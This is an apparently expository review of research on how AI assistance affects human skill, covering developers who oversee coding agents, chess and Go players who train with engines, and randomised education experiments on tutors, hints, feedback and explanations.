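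Long-term studies of working professionals have mostly measured activity and self-reports rather than skill. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. They may have deleted more because they caught a larger share of errors or because there were more errors to catch. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed engineers' own accounts of their work, which shifted modestly towards checking. More practice at checking should help if they check carefully. Maier and colleagues call for long-term research on whether experienced developers lose skill. We won't know until someone repeatedly tests the same professionals without AI over several years.

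### When an agent does the writing

The Trio trial used a chat assistant, but many programmers now use coding agents, which plan the work, edit the files and run the program themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a restricted chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, and asked them to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses.

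The agent users produced more accurate websites but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did not do much better than the chatbot users, even though they started from better code.

Agents also hid differences in ability. Students who knew more about web programming built better websites with the chatbot, but with the agent everyone did well regardless of what they knew. In both groups, students who knew more still tended to understand their code better.

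Students who reviewed the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who let it apply changes automatically (78% of questions right, compared with 62%). But the groups had only seven and six students, and those who reviewed the changes had known more to begin with. Even the students who reviewed the changes understood less than the average chatbot user.

Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from having a general skill. A student who can't explain the website the agent built may still be able to debug a different one. But programmers usually have to oversee a particular program, so they can miss errors if they understand it poorly, even when their general skill is intact.

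Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this directly. The 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and developers, each wrote one short program alone and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third program, from an existing library or an AI, that the participant had never seen.

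| Program | Planted errors found | Average time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written by the participant with AI | 80.0% | 60 seconds |
| New to the participant | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

People who work with AI seem to understand the resulting code less well than code they wrote themselves, but much better than code they have never seen. Writing with AI took about ten minutes less, while searching the AI-assisted program for errors took only half a minute more. Someone who spent even part of the saved time on checking might well make up the difference, but the participants did not noticeably do more to verify the AI-assisted code before handing it in.

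The test has an important weakness as a measure of oversight. The researchers planted the errors after the participants had finished, so people could find them by remembering the original code. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59% of the errors they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Memory is no help when the AI made the mistake, because the faulty code is the only version the programmer has seen.

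For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise agents. Much of the supervision happened before the agent wrote anything, when developers limited what it was allowed to do, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, and concentrated on reviewing the code afterwards.

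Most took shortcuts in that review. They skimmed, assumed the agent had followed the plan, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also tended to trust the agent on things they didn't know, where they were least able to catch its errors. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the agent's code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

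These interviews describe a small group in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They don't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may have been enough. Reviewing a week's worth of code the same way would be riskier. In a survey of experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 were concerned about subtle bugs passing review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

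### Reading, writing or testing?

If agents write most of the code, programmers might reasonably let some skills lapse. A developer in Dhanorkar's study argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then treat the code as a black box. When requirements change, they would update the tests and have the AI write the program again.

Relying on tests could work well for some software, but a test covers only the cases that someone thought of. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and an agent writes code that gives it only on orders above £50. Tests with orders of £20 and £80 will pass. A test with an order of £50 will catch the error if whoever wrote the test knew the rule. If the agent wrote the tests too, it may have made the same mistake in them, in which case they will all pass.

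Reading the code wouldn't solve this problem by itself, because a reviewer can see "above £50" and still approve it if they don't know what the shop promised its customers. Both reading and testing depend on knowing what the program is supposed to do, and that knowledge may be the most valuable thing a human reviewer has.

*PROBE* (2026) gives some support for this. It had ten AI models search software for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs that the software's maintainers had fixed. The best set-up found only 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs. The models' other findings were mostly real bugs too, but of a different kind, with too many local slips such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. Maintainers often learn about bugs from users' complaints, so a human reviewer might not have found the rest by reading the code. Still, the results suggest that people add least when they hunt for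 local slips. These are the errors that Oertel and colleagues planted, including flipped conditions and numbers that were off by one, so a programmer could do badly on their test and still be good at finding the errors that AI models miss.

Reading the code still matters when a test fails and the agent can't fix the problem, or when the software is too important to treat as a black box. One of Dhanorkar's developers approves every line of serious work because colleagues' decisions depend on someone knowing exactly how the code works. But the developer who released the Go feature also read every line, and reading catches errors only if the reader knows the language well enough to recognize them.

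People may acquire that knowledge by writing code. In the Trio trial, people who had to write their own programs became better at debugging, and in Balepur's study even careful review taught people less about their code than writing it did. Hardly anyone needs to remember Trio's syntax, but writing code could still be worth practising, even if it is no longer part of the job.

The benefit may come from solving errors, though, rather than from writing code. In the Trio trial, the people without AI also met more errors and had to solve them. An hour of tracking down an agent's real mistakes might teach as much as an hour of writing code, and it would be closer to the work programmers will be doing. None of these studies compared the two.

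## What do chess and Go show about human skill beside stronger machines?

Most studies of doctors and programmers who use AI last a few years at most. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2010 a $50 program on a home PC could beat most grandmasters. As engines (programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves) improved, people contributed less and less to games in which they could consult one. Yet people who train with engines seem to have become better at playing without them.

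### The amateurs who beat the grandmasters

A chess centaur is a person and an engine playing as one side. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes an early centaur match, in a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and Veselin Topalov each had a PC running an engine beside the board. They drew 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, but ten games are weak evidence, and both players had little time to consult their engines.

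The more famous event is a 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess, in which players could use any help they liked. In Kasparov's account, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters with computers and of Hydra, a chess supercomputer. He concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" beats both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine but a worse process. People often cite the story as evidence that humans will stay useful beside stronger machines.

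ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) confirms the result and names the winners as Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated just under 1400, playing as ZackS. Some of their opponents were about 1,000 rating points stronger, a gap at which the weaker player normally scores less than 1% of the points. In the final, ZackS beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a colleague rated over 2600. The margin was one win and three draws, but ZackS had also won both earlier stages by a full point.

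"Weak human" is misleading, though, because the two had a lot of specialised chess knowledge that their ratings didn't capture, including some of the skill needed to oversee an engine. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain that they knew how each of their engines misjudged certain types of position. In the deciding game they used an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and they were still following their preparation at move 17. At move 23 they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because another suited their plan better.

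The rest of the field also fits the "better process" explanation less well. Before the final, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer, because six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players using engines. Both Hydra machines had already been eliminated, but one engine playing without human help had reached the quarter-finals.

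We have only the winners' word that no grandmaster helped them, but their later results make it easier to believe. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) includes a rating list that puts their team, ZackS, 33rd of 118 after 65 games, above at least one grandmaster. The amateurs were good at freestyle chess, but not the best. Among teams with 30 or more games, the highest rated was headed by Vasik Rajlich, a strong player who had written the engine Rybka. On these ratings, his team would score about 67% against ZackS.

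### What people added as engines improved

Engines soon caught up. A team driven by Hydra won the second freestyle tournament, in 2006. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the following year, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in the main stage of the sixth tournament, which had 112 participants.

That machine finished only sixth of ten in the final. According to Nickel, it lost its first game to a centaur that steered it into a known opening and then set up an attack. The attack relied on a sacrifice several moves later, too far ahead for the machine to detect in time. But the fourth-placed team let its engine play alone in seven of its nine games, so even the final was not a clear victory for human help.

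The evidence on move quality is also mixed. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to judge games from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same moves as that engine, but slightly fewer than half of the top places when ranked by lowest average error. Many of the engine-only games allowed more thinking time, which may have helped the engines.

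By 2014 the centaurs' advantage was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports interim results from a tournament with 30 players. In 96 games against engines playing alone, centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 56%. They had the white pieces, and so the first move, more often than the engines did. Weighting the two colours equally lowers the score to about 54%, which could easily be due to chance. Against a private engine on very powerful hardware, the centaurs only broke even, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws.

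One game from that event is a good example of over-reliance. Erdogan Günes, playing as a centaur, had a winning attack, but several engines rated the winning move as no better than a draw. Günes trusted them and exchanged pieces into an equal endgame. His opponent had meanwhile noticed the danger because he was running a different engine, Komodo, which was more use here than a person's own judgement. In later tests, one popular engine took 80 minutes to show any sign that the move might be better than a draw.

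People could also lose games that their engines would have drawn. Molina, who played in the same tournament, thought that 95% of the chess was of the highest quality but that blunders and missed games strongly affected the standings (*Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, 2014). In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine came first and the best centaur third.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch studied what kind of human skill still mattered by comparing results for 112 people in ordinary chess, centaur chess, and tournaments where people chose and tuned an engine that then played alone.

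| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Change in the chance of winning when a person's own chess rating is 183 points higher | +22 percentage points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In centaur chess, a person whose earlier record was one standard deviation better was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. That record was unrelated to the person's ordinary chess rating, so working well with an engine seems to be a separate skill from playing well alone. However, some of the difference in results may come from better computers, and good players may have had less reason to keep entering centaur events. Ratings in the centaur and ordinary tournaments were similar at first but diverged later.

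In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use engines, and most games in recent world championship finals have been drawn. Edwards (2023) recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In that final, 119 of the 136 games were drawn and one player lost 13 of the other 17, according to a count posted on a chess forum, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without that player's games, 116 of 120 were drawn. By November 2023 the next final had produced 55 results, all draws, according to a discussion titled *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023).

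These draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, because good play by both sides should usually end in a draw and no engines entered on their own for comparison. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards says that the long-term plans in his recent games were "human inspired and directed" and that computers only checked them. In one of those games he spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to advance a single pawn. He thought he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. The game was drawn, although he may well have seen something that the engines could not.

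### Players who train with engines and compete without them

Go offers the clearest evidence on unaided skill, because superhuman programs arrived suddenly. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the professional's move and after the best move KataGo could find. The smaller the gap, the better the professional's move.

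By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis allows for differences between players, so stronger newcomers can't easily explain the rise.

Some of this improvement probably came from memorising the programs' moves, but Shin and colleagues give good reasons to think that not all of it did. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games no longer follow any previously recorded sequence by move 21. Professionals also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommended line.

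The study also measures novelty by finding the first move in each game that produces a sequence nobody had played before. After 2016 these moves came earlier, and they improved from 0.61 points below other moves at the same stage of the game on the quality index to about 0.09 points below. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to explore and that exploring improved their decisions. This may be true, but novel moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones, and players who had simply become stronger would also have played better novel moves.

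The study had no group of professionals without access to AI, so it can't measure the skill left behind in the strict sense. It also doesn't cover play after move 60. Still, it is hard to think of a cause other than AI for such a sudden improvement after 66 nearly flat years.

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) have something closer to a comparison group for chess in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, because early chess computers did not reach all players at the same time. They found that the computers helped players improve by standing in for scarce human training partners. But players who practised against computers didn't meet typical human mistakes, so they didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

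Kasparov also credits computers with producing younger grandmasters. Bobby Fischer became one at 15 in 1958, and nobody broke that record until 1991. By 2010 players had broken it 20 more times, and the youngest was 12. Better coaching or more tournaments could explain part of this trend, but we would not expect it if growing up with strong engines had stopped children from learning chess.

### Why the two records differ

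Centaur scores measure the joint accuracy of a person and an engine, whereas professional Go games measure unaided human skill. A person can therefore get better at the game while no longer adding anything to the engine's play.

Players' skill probably grew because of how they use engines. They train with engines but have to compete without them, so a player who relies on the engine for all the analysis in training will play worse in the next tournament. Every serious game also tests their unaided skill and has a published result. A doctor or programmer who always has AI at work has no such incentive to keep their own skill and is not tested without the AI.

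Feedback is also fast and exact. After a game, a player can review each move, see within seconds where they went wrong, and try alternatives. By then the player has made every decision and can compare their own reasoning with the engine's analysis. Someone who sees the engine's move first may never do that reasoning. Players also memorise engine moves before a game, especially for the opening, so engine advice sometimes comes first. The Go and chess studies can't show which of these features matters most, and experiments that vary the timing of advice are better evidence.

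### How much of this carries over to medicine and software?

Medicine has few of these features. AI Consult comments while the clinical officer is still writing up the visit, and polyp software draws its box while the endoscopist is still looking. Feedback is slow and incomplete. A laboratory can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma, but the endoscopist may never hear about one they missed. Professional Go players also have far more time and reason to study their mistakes than a busy clinician has.

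Software is somewhat closer to chess and Go because tests can show within seconds that a program fails, though they don't catch every error. There is also weak evidence that AI-like practice helped Codeforces users who reached a supervised contest without AI, which fits the experience of Go. But most programmers never enter such contests, and their employers let them use AI every day.

An even bigger difference is that Go professionals don't have to catch KataGo's mistakes. If a player copies a slight misjudgement from the program, a human opponent probably can't exploit it, but if a clinician copies an AI's misdiagnosis, the patient may be harmed whether or not anyone notices. The Go study is therefore good evidence that people can keep gaining skill beside a much stronger machine, but it doesn't show that they get better at overseeing one.

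Centaurs did have to oversee their engines, but ordinary chess skill didn't help them much. A radiologist's ability to find cancer matters more. Chess ratings lost their importance once engines were so strong that few people could see what the engines missed. Radiology hasn't reached that point, at least with the system in the UK experiment, where readers working alone caught most of the cancers that the AI had missed.

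Hospitals could copy the way chess players train. Radiologists could read old scans alone, commit to an answer, and then see both the AI's reading and the confirmed diagnosis. The scans should include cancers that the AI missed. Otherwise, radiologists may not learn to catch those errors, just as the players who trained against chess computers never learned to exploit mistakes they hadn't seen.

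## Which kinds of assistance leave people more able?

Chess players who study with an engine usually choose a move themselves, find out how good it was and then look at a better one. Software for doctors or programmers could require any of these steps, or none. Its designers have to decide how much help to give, because help makes a task easier now, but holding some of it back may teach more. Education researchers call this long-standing problem the assistance dilemma, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies it to AI.

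In several experiments, people received different kinds of AI help, or none, and were then tested without it. Some AI users did worse than the comparison group and others did better, so it matters what the AI did for them and what the comparison group had instead.

### A chatbot and a tutor in maths lessons

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students solved practice problems with one of three kinds of support (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). One group had only their notes and textbook. A second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with added instructions meant to protect learning. According to PsyPost, the students were in grades nine to eleven and had four 90-minute sessions. In each session,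 they took an exam without AI a few minutes after the practice, on problems that matched the practice ones.

The table gives the differences from the group without AI, on a scale where full marks are 1.

| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI | 95% interval for the exam, from the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +0.137 | −0.054 | −0.124 to 0.015 |
| GPT Tutor | +0.361 | −0.004 | −0.042 to 0.033 |

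Bastani and colleagues also report these results as percentages. Compared with students without AI, students given GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam, while those given GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice. The percentages are large partly because the scores were low, as they imply that students without AI earned less than a third of the marks.

Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice marks, then did about as well on the exam as students who had worked from a textbook. A school that judged the two tools by practice marks would think that both had taught a lot. The students may have made the same mistake, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that AI users overestimated how much they had learned.

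The 17% loss, the figure people usually quote, is less certain than it looked. The experiment assigned whole classrooms to each kind of support, and students in one classroom share a teacher and affect each other's work. The 2,848 results therefore carry much less information than the same number from unrelated students. Bastani and colleagues allowed for this, but with a method that can understate the uncertainty when there are few classrooms. There were 44, of which 13 had GPT Base. The analysis also adjusted for differences between teachers, but six of the 13 GPT Base classrooms had teachers with no classroom in another group, so those six offered no comparison between treatments under the same teacher.

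In October 2026 Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two methods designed for small numbers of groups. The estimated exam loss stayed at 0.054, but its p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.11 with one method and 0.10 with the other. The gains during practice remained clear. The estimated exam loss also shrinks to 0.020 without the adjustment for teachers.

GPT Base may still have done harm. A loss is still the best estimate, and the interval includes losses more than twice as large as the published one. The reanalysis also weakens the popular conclusion that GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented harm. GPT Tutor users scored 0.050 higher on the exam than GPT Base users, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.120, so the experiment did not clearly show that one design left users with more skill than the other.

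There is some evidence of harm over a longer period. In a working paper cited by Trattner, Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered scores on closed-book exams. Students chose whether to adopt AI, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how well the analysis accounts for other differences between early and late adopters.

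### Having to solve the next one alone

A much larger experiment in Tennessee avoided the classroom problem by assigning students individually. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students who used a maths practice website. Everyone had videos, exercises and worked solutions, and half also had an AI tutor designed not to give direct answers. Separately, half of the students had a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. All the students took a short test about a week later.

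The mastery rule raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it did not clearly improve test scores by itself. Students who had the AI tutor completed about one question fewer and spent longer on each, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake.

Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the test question about the first topic they had practised. There was essentially no difference on the equivalent question about a topic they hadn't practised. Three points is small, but the students had only one practice session, and practising the topic at all raised scores by about the same amount. The result is only marginally significant and is the most favourable of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

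Oreopoulos and colleagues give a plausible explanation. Under the mastery rule, a student who gets an answer from the AI still has to solve the next question, and so has a reason to ask how the method works. Without the rule, the student can take the answer and move on.

AI tutoring has also done well against human tutoring. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial of LearnLM, an AI tutor whose messages a human checked before students saw them. The human tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with little or no editing. Students who used LearnLM succeeded on 66% of the harder topics that followed, compared with 61% for students with human tutors alone and 56% for students who got fixed hints. This suggests AI can teach well when somebody sets it up to teach, but most people don't use it that way at work.

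### Giving up sooner

Ordinary assistants usually give a complete answer to anyone who asks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on the effects of this, with 1,222 people in the US. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The other two experiments used the same design with 11 fraction problems and with five reading questions. Each took about 15 minutes or less.

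| Experiment | People recruited | Problems solved without AI (AI group, comparison group) | Problems skipped (AI group, comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 201 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants who had the AI could still pass. After all exclusions, the comparison group had lost 26% of its members and the AI group 3%. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. The 6-point gap is the better estimate for fractions. It is a small effect (0.20 standard deviations), though the AI group had used the assistant for only 11 problems.

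AI users also skipped more problems, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a loss of persistence. They suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slow, and that people who rarely struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. In the second experiment the difference in skipping could easily be chance, but it was significant in the other two.

Even if the AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers. People had little reason to keep trying because their pay did not depend on the number of correct answers. A clinician with a sick patient would presumably persist for longer. People were also tested immediately after losing the AI, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

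How people used the AI seems to matter, although Liu and colleagues did not randomise this. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and people who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. The 37 people who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Neither group had any help from AI, so the 12-point gap mostly reflects the kind of person who declines it. People who ask only for hints may also be more capable or determined than average, and might have scored above 76% if they had never had the AI, so their result does not show that hints are harmless. The pretest scores of these groups did not differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences.

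### When practice with AI teaches more

The strongest result in AI's favour comes from a study of writing practice. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gave 2,238 people a lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that instantly applied the principles, some rewrote it alone, and the rest did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI and with copying and pasting disabled.

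People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.41 standard deviations a day later, when 87% of participants came back for another test. The AI group had also made much less effort, with about a quarter as many keystrokes. When Lira and colleagues showed the design to 150 outsiders, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

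In another experiment, with 2,997 people, the AI tool beat a web search for examples and tips by 0.46 standard deviations, and beat personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience by 0.20. A final experiment helps explain why. People who only looked at a letter the AI had revised, without practising further, improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so they seem to have learned from the example.

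There are two reasons for caution. The quality score measured how well a letter followed the five principles the tool was built to apply. When independent raters chose which applicant they would rather interview, the advantage over practising alone was smaller (54% against 50%), and the advantage over professional editors disappeared (51% each). Practising alone was also a weak comparison, because people who rewrote one letter by themselves did no better the next day than people who had not practised at all.

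The writing results may differ from those on fractions because the AI showed writers something they wouldn't otherwise have seen. In Liu's experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct one, with or without AI, so the AI could save people effort but showed them little they wouldn't have found out anyway. In the main writing experiment, people who practised alone had general examples of the principles but never saw a well-edited cover letter, as the AI's users did. The type of skill may matter too, because people can copy a clear layout after seeing it once but usually need to practise the steps of a calculation.

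If this explanation is right, an AI should help most where good examples and feedback are scarce. A clinical officer in a remote clinic with no senior colleague could learn a lot from a tool that staff in a teaching hospital would learn little from. Nobody has tested this directly.

Some help may make little difference to skill either way. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a game in which they caught moving objects of different values. They played two eight-minute blocks, each with or without an AI that suggested where to click next. People scored higher with the AI, but those who lost it after the first block showed no decline in skill and no lasting benefit from having seen its suggestions.

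The relevant groups had only 48 people each, so a simple comparison could have missed a loss or gain smaller than about half a standard deviation. The players also had to move and aim for themselves even when they followed every suggestion, and the AI showed them where to go without explaining the plan behind it.

### Effort and the cost of asking

The writing experiments show that AI doesn't always reduce learning by reducing effort. Still, people who do more of the thinking while using AI often do better later. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports this pattern in two problem-solving studies, and it also appeared in the Trio programming trial. This evidence doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the better results, because people chose how hard to think.

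One way to test effort is to make help more expensive. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues randomly varied the price of revealing one object's position. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents, and a hint cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. The difference in price was therefore only about a cent, but people with cheap hints requested 6.7 on average and people with expensive hints requested 3.3. (With 82 people in the two groups, even this difference is not beyond doubt.)

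In the final phase without AI, people who had paid the higher price for help took 87 seconds per puzzle, compared with 112 seconds for those who had paid the lower price, and the two groups were about equally accurate. This is some evidence that putting a small price on asking can preserve skill, or at least speed, while keeping help available, although the test came within the hour.

Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before their first request. People who worked alone for a larger share of the time gained more skill. After accounting for this and starting ability, the number of requests made no detectable difference. Delaying requests may therefore help more than making fewer of them. But this part of the study wasn't randomised, and people who were improving quickly could also have gone longer without help. An earlier experiment by the same group, *The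 Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limit. It found that heavy users of AI did worse than similar people who didn't use it, while light users did about as well.

People who intend to use AI help sparingly may still end up using it heavily. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week chess course in which some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, and others got help only at moments the system selected. Students with help on demand asked for it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The other group improved steadily over the same period and eventually caught up. The article argues that the students with help on demand understood the risk and took the easy option anyway.

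### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to keep people thinking is to make them commit to an answer before the AI gives its own. Researchers call this and similar designs cognitive forcing. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, though that doesn't necessarily mean people became more skilled.

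The evidence on later skill is much weaker. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who saw the AI's advice before choosing with people who had to choose first, and found no significant difference in what they learned. Trattner's study of health claims made a similar comparison and was inconclusive.

In a fake news study described by MIT Media Lab, participants judged news items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot, and then judged new items without it, in three sessions over four weeks. They became more accurate during the conversations. But Trattner reports that their accuracy before each conversation did not detectably improve over the four weeks, and that their accuracy on the new items declined. The study had no comparison group over the same weeks, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused the decline. Participants may have lost interest. Still, deciding first and then hearing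 the AI's reasons was evidently not enough to clearly improve their unaided accuracy.

It is still sensible for a radiologist to decide before seeing the AI's answer, because this limits automation bias on the case at hand and leaves a record of the radiologist's own judgment. The claim that it also builds skill needs better evidence.

### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Most AI explanations give reasons for the AI's own answer. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people learn more from a contrastive explanation of why that answer is better than the one they would have chosen. They tested this with 628 people who recommended exercise for fictional characters. For one character, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggests pilates. The ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle, sociable and possible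 indoors. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates is better because it does more for flexibility.

To produce the contrastive explanations, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on ordinary people's. The second model predicted the most likely wrong answer, and a language model explained how it differed from the first model's choice. Participants did five cases alone, 14 with one of the designs, and five more alone. Those given contrastive explanations improved significantly more than those given ordinary ones, and made equally good decisions while using the AI. Participants seemed to learn less when the explanations compared the AI's choice with a random alternative instead of the predicted mistake, although that difference was only marginally significant.

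This is the best evidence here that changing what an AI says, rather than how much it helps, can affect later skill. But the final test came immediately after the practice, and the main result is that one kind of explanation worked better than another. That result doesn't show whether AI users learned more than people without AI.

The design could also easily cause mis-skilling, because the AI sometimes argued persuasively for a common mistake. It was right in about 71% of the practice cases. In the rest, the researchers had it recommend the exercise that ordinary people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the explanation compared this with another wrong answer. A follow-up could test for mis-skilling by including more cases of the same kind in the final round and scoring them separately.

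### Feedback on every case

Feedback after each decision seems the most natural way to keep people from learning to repeat an AI's errors. In the tissue experiment, the medical students who adopted a biased AI's mistakes never found out which of their answers were wrong.

Cabitza and Vicente (2026) ran the diagnosis experiment described earlier, in which only some of the medical students got feedback. Of the 289 students, 221 had one of three kinds of AI support: advice alone, advice with the AI's confidence level, or advice followed by the correct answer. The table shows these 221 students' later accuracy without AI.

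| | 30 cases with a hidden sign | 40 other cases | All 70 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 48.0% | 78.3% | 65.3% |
| Advice and confidence | 46.2% | 80.1% | 65.5% |
| Advice and feedback | 55.8% | 74.2% | 66.3% |

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that feedback raised the score on the hidden-sign cases by 7.8 points compared with advice alone (95% interval 0.5 to 15.1). Cabitza and Vicente take this as evidence that the students learned to recognise the sign, but the students may only have become more willing to answer "positive", which was the right answer in all 30 cases. A better test would add cases that look similar but lack the sign, so researchers could calculate d′.

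The researchers also assigned students by birth month instead of at random. This is probably harmless, but it requires assuming that birth month is unrelated to performance.

### What the experiments varied

Of the ingredients that might protect skill, researchers have randomised some and only observed others.

| Ingredient | Assigned at random? | Later result without AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
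| Deciding before seeing the advice | Yes (Buçinca and colleagues) | No difference detected | Minutes |
| Contrastive explanations | Yes (Buçinca and colleagues) | More skill than with ordinary explanations | Minutes |
| A higher price for hints | Yes (Wu and colleagues) | Faster, equally accurate | Under an hour |
| More time working alone | No (Wu and colleagues) | Larger gains | Under an hour |
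| Asking for hints instead of answers | No (Liu and colleagues) | More problems solved | Minutes |
| The correct answer after each case | By birth month (Cabitza and Vicente) | Better on one type of case, similar overall | Next phase of the task |
| An AI-edited example | Yes (Lira and colleagues) | Better letters than practising alone | One day |
| An AI tutor combined with a mastery rule | Yes (Oreopoulos and colleagues) | About 3 points better on one practised topic | One week |

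The randomised tests also don't fully isolate each feature of the assistance. In Buçinca's experiment, for example, people who chose before seeing an explanation got one that addressed their actual choice, while the others got one that addressed a predicted choice. Because the timing and the content changed together, a benefit from one could have masked a harm from the other.

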